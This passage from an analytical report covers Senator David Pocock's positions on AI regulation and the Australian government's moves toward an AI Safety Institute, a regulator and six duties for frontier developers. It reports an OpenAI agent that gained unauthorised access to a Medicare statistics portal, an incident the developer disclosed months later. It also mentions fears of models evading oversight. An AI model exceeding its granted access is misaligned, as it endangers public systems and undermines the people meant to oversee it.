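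Weatherall called the institute a critical step but doubted that its funding was enough, and reported strong support at the conference for a much larger budget. No increase appears to have followed by early December 2026. The government has instead proposed a separate AI safety regulator to handle enforcement, which the institute cannot do (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

### Did Pocock bring it about?

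Pocock can claim to have backed an institute early. He argued for one in August 2024 and recommended it in writing that November, when his committee's thirteen recommendations left it out. The government acted a year later, but nothing public connects his recommendation to its decision. Ayres and Charlton did not mention him in their announcement, and after the 2025 election the government no longer needed his vote when it had the Greens' support. His recorded questions about the institute at Senate estimates seem to start only after the announcement, so they are better evidence that he scrutinised the institute than that he helped bring it about.

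Many others were also pushing for an institute. More than 40 Australian experts asked for one in a joint submission to the 2024 inquiry, and experts repeated the demand in an open letter in March 2025. The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering wanted one too. Foreign partners already had institutes and a network that Australia could join. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) describes the announcement as fulfilling a promise Labor had made before the election. If so, Labor committed to the institute while Husic was still minister and under pressure from several sides.

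There was also a political reason to choose an institute over the laws Pocock wanted alongside it. The Strategist argued in April 2025 that an AI Act might draw Australia into a trade dispute with the United States, and that an institute carried no such risk. A US industry association representing Amazon, Google and Meta was already complaining about the proposed rules. Within about a week of announcing the institute, the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing law and left out the mandatory guardrails.

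## How dangerous does he think frontier AI is, what binding rules does he want, and how has the government answered?

Pocock talks mostly about current or near-term harms: false content in politics, lost jobs, copied creative work and the cost of data centres. The campaigners for an AI safety institute also feared catastrophic misuse and a loss of human control, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. Pocock has supported those campaigners without clearly adopting their view of the worst cases.

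### What he has said about the risks

In his November 2024 comments, the danger Pocock himself described was to elections. "AI and mis and disinformation are threatening democracies around the world," he wrote, and he thought Australia was clearly underprepared. Sadler, not Pocock, made the remark about frontier risks. The phrase "catastrophic harm" appeared in press coverage of the inquiry, but Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, attributed it to the inquiry as a whole. Pocock endorsed the chair's recommendations, but this is weak evidence of his views on weapons or loss of control, because the committee did not base its case for covering general-purpose models on those risks.

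His warnings at estimates in December 2025 and June 2026 were stronger but not much more specific. He said more when he dissented from a joint parliamentary committee's report on AI in November 2026. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, quotes him as saying that the major parties "are not taking the risks of AI seriously". The risks he then named were economic and environmental, including unemployment, inflation and resulting interest rate rises, fewer new homes, higher power and fuel prices, higher emissions and pressure on drinking water.

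In these statements, Pocock does not mention extinction or an AI system escaping human control. This does not mean he thinks such outcomes are unlikely, and he has asked for a public body whose work includes testing for them. But quoting witnesses does not show that he shares their views.

Some of his claims about nearer harms are also open to dispute. He said Australians were already losing their jobs to AI. In April 2026 the Australian Government had cited an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency saw no large-scale displacement and did not expect the biggest effects for at least a decade. Both could be right about the present, since some people can lose their jobs without mass unemployment. But the analysis is already weak as a forecast because it assumed the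 capabilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Pocock also claimed that data centres are adding to inflation and building costs, but CPA's article gives no figures to support this.

### From the guardrails to existing law

In November 2024, Pocock called for the mandatory guardrails, a law on how people use AI "in high-risk settings" that would apply to hiring software as much as to frontier models.

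The government never introduced that law. It released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Four months later, in its reply to the Senate inquiry, it said established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". It listed laws on privacy, consumer protection, competition, online safety, work and discrimination, among others. The reply does not mention the mandatory guardrails.

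The government grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one. It gave Pocock's calls for guardrails and a national safety centre the same general answer as seven of the committee's thirteen recommendations, relying on existing law and the new AI Safety Institute. The institute is roughly the body Pocock had asked for, but the response did not include the binding duties he wanted.

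The government deferred one of his other two recommendations and partly met the other. On AI in elections, it cited its own lapsed bill and put off any change until a parliamentary committee had finished reviewing the 2025 election. It added that an official taskforce had found no AI interference in the running of that election. On copyright, where Pocock had asked for stronger enforcement, the government had ruled out an exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers train models on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. It was also consulting on licensing and on a cheaper way to enforce small claims.

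The government argued that strong existing protections already deal with many of the risks, and that it could add to them as new dangers emerged. Its examples included the 2024 changes to the criminal law on sexual deepfakes and a promised "digital duty of care" for online platforms. It also wanted domestic rules to fit with international ones, to reduce friction for business and support innovation. Relying on existing law is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, because discrimination law binds the employer whatever software the employer uses. It works less well for the developer of a frontier model, because much of the law on the government's list applies only once somebody has suffered harm, a weakness the industry department had acknowledged in 2024.

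In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, the software engineer Hunter Jay complained that the government had ignored what he considered the main dangers, the misuse of highly capable models and the loss of control over them. He feared that people could use such models to engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. He also thought that within two to five years models might be able to evade human oversight, so that whatever values they had acquired in training would shape the future more than people did. He argued that a government replying to a report on nuclear power would discuss physical safety, even though nuclear power's risks are smaller and scientists understand them better.

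Jay's complaint about misuse is slightly overstated. The reply cites the Department of Home Affairs' view that AI will "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks". It also mentions a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology, though such a group places no duty on developers. He was right about loss of control, since the reply does not discuss models that resist oversight. In his letter, Jay also argues for government action on catastrophic risk much more directly than Pocock did in his 2024 comments.

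### The change of course in 2026

The government returned to binding rules in July 2026, though at first for purposes other than frontier safety. In a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese promised to legislate national standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in his own department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected to bring the legislation to parliament in early 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, a release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, presented the standards as a way to capture AI's opportunities, share its benefits and keep Australians safe. The office was to begin with data centres and copyright. The following week, ministers published a list of safety priorities. According to a summary by Henry Fraser of the Queensland University of Technology, it included the duty of care, privacy, safety at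 work, surveillance pricing and automated decisions by government. These protections for consumers and workers have little to do with pathogens or loss of control.

The government turned its attention to frontier developers after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported this only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese said nobody's personal details had been obtained, but called the incident "completely unacceptable". His government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November.

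On the same day Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies, meaning the developers of the most technologically advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) and So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, both describe them. A company operating in Australia would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
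2. identify and manage serious risks from its models;
3. allow independent evaluation of those models;
4. report incidents to the government quickly;
5. publish and maintain a framework for safety and security;
6. adapt as the technology and the standards change.

The reporting duty most directly addresses the Medicare case, in which the government waited about three months to hear from OpenAI. Its scope is still uncertain. According to So, it covers cybersecurity incidents, while the rapid review separately asked the government to consider compulsory reports of "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A company might see such behaviour in its own tests long before anyone outside suffers a breach, so requiring these reports too would give the government much earlier warning.

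Independent evaluation could matter even more, because a legal duty would give evaluators a claim to the access that the AI Safety Institute now has to negotiate. What they learned would depend on whether they saw the model before release and what the company let them examine. The duty to publish a framework is weaker by itself. Several large developers already publish one, and unless the law sets minimum content, a company could comply while promising very little.

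A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and work with the institute. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator could enforce "significant penalties", but the government has not specified amounts. Neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes mentions a power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails an evaluation. A fine might deter a small developer, but one of the largest could treat a modest fine as a business expense. The review also asked ministers to examine a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", separate from the six duties.

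Albanese said other countries had shown what happens "without guardrails or standards", but he was not reviving the 2024 guardrails, which would have bound anyone who developed or used high-risk AI. The six new duties apply only to frontier developers, so an employer who screens job applicants with AI would remain under existing law. The new package also drops the duties to tell people when AI makes a decision about them and to let them challenge it. The 2024 list, however, did not include prompt reporting of incidents, and it left open whether anyone outside the company would assess a model. The new package is therefore probably better suited to catastrophic risks, but it does nothing about the everyday high-risk uses that Pocock had also wanted the law to cover.

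It is also not yet law. According to So, the government "has established" the regulator, but White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, more accurately described the announcement as plans. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation and intended to consult further, whereas Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected it in early 2027. The reports probably differ because the government means to put the duties into the wider standards bill, for which it had already given the early 2027 date in July. By early December it had not published a bill.

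The first reactions were mostly friendly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She said Australia would first have to attract the computing power that companies use to train models, and that copyright licensing was the main obstacle.

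Her argument is incomplete, because a country can fine a company that sells there regardless of where the company trained its model. The argument is stronger for evaluation before release, since a developer with little at stake in Australia could offer its newest model elsewhere first. Pocock rejects this argument, or something close to it. In November he accused the major parties of relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'" and of being determined to bring American companies' frontier training to Australia.

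### The joint committee and Pocock's dissent

He made that accusation in response to a new inquiry. Both houses of parliament resolved on 20 August 2026 to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed credit for the Coalition, calling the committee an opposition initiative that the government had backed. In 2024, Pocock had supported a Labor chair's recommendations against Coalition dissent. This time the Labor chair, Jo Briskey, worked with a Liberal co-chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, and Pocock opposed both major parties.

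The first open quarrel was over a letter of early advice that the committee sent the prime minister on 13 October. The committee asked for more investment in AI infrastructure, closer oversight of government systems, and changes to copyright settings so that creators would be paid and keep control of their work. Pocock alleged that an adviser in the prime minister's office had vetted the recommendations beforehand. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the news agency AAP saw the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing real scrutiny.

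Briskey and Duniam insisted the committee was working independently, and Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter. The Queenslander does not report either of them denying the adviser had marked up a draft. The document is good evidence that the prime minister's office reviewed the advice before formally receiving it, which is an odd way to treat a committee that is supposed to scrutinise the government, but it does not establish that the office changed any recommendation.

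The final report came out on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It covered issues including copyright payments and the new safety regulator. Pocock responded with a 69-page dissenting report, arguing that the committee's recommendations were too weak on some matters of public concern and did not address others, and that the "bipartisan approach" favoured foreign AI companies over Australians.

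CPA says the dissent sets out evidence for "more stringent safeguards", but the detailed proposals in CPA's account concern data centres and copyright. It lists no proposals on testing frontier models, reporting incidents or controlling dangerous capabilities to compare with the government's six duties. The account therefore doesn't make clear whether Pocock wants a regulator that can block a release or would accept the six duties if the penalties were high enough. The guardrails he endorsed in 2024 are only a rough guide, since he backed them before the government had proposed any rules specifically for frontier companies.

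He was much more precise about the industry's costs. He wants a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue, which he expects to raise $500 million, implying taxable revenue of about $10 billion. The Point quotes him as saying Australia spends about $500 million each year on new social and affordable housing through a federal fund. He would also pause all data centre approvals until strict rules were in place, including a ban on gas as a primary power source, and would apply those rules to centres already operating or under construction. In 2024 he asked for a bill to strengthen the Copyright Act, but he now wants the government to leave the Act alone, enforce it and help creators negotiate licences. He fears that any amendment would favour the technology companies, and would allow one only after full consultation and with the consent of most rights holders. Requiring their consent would give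 private owners a veto over parliament, and it would be hard to apply because nobody keeps a full list of rights holders. The joint committee instead backed a new way to compensate artists whose work trains AI, while the music industry opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).
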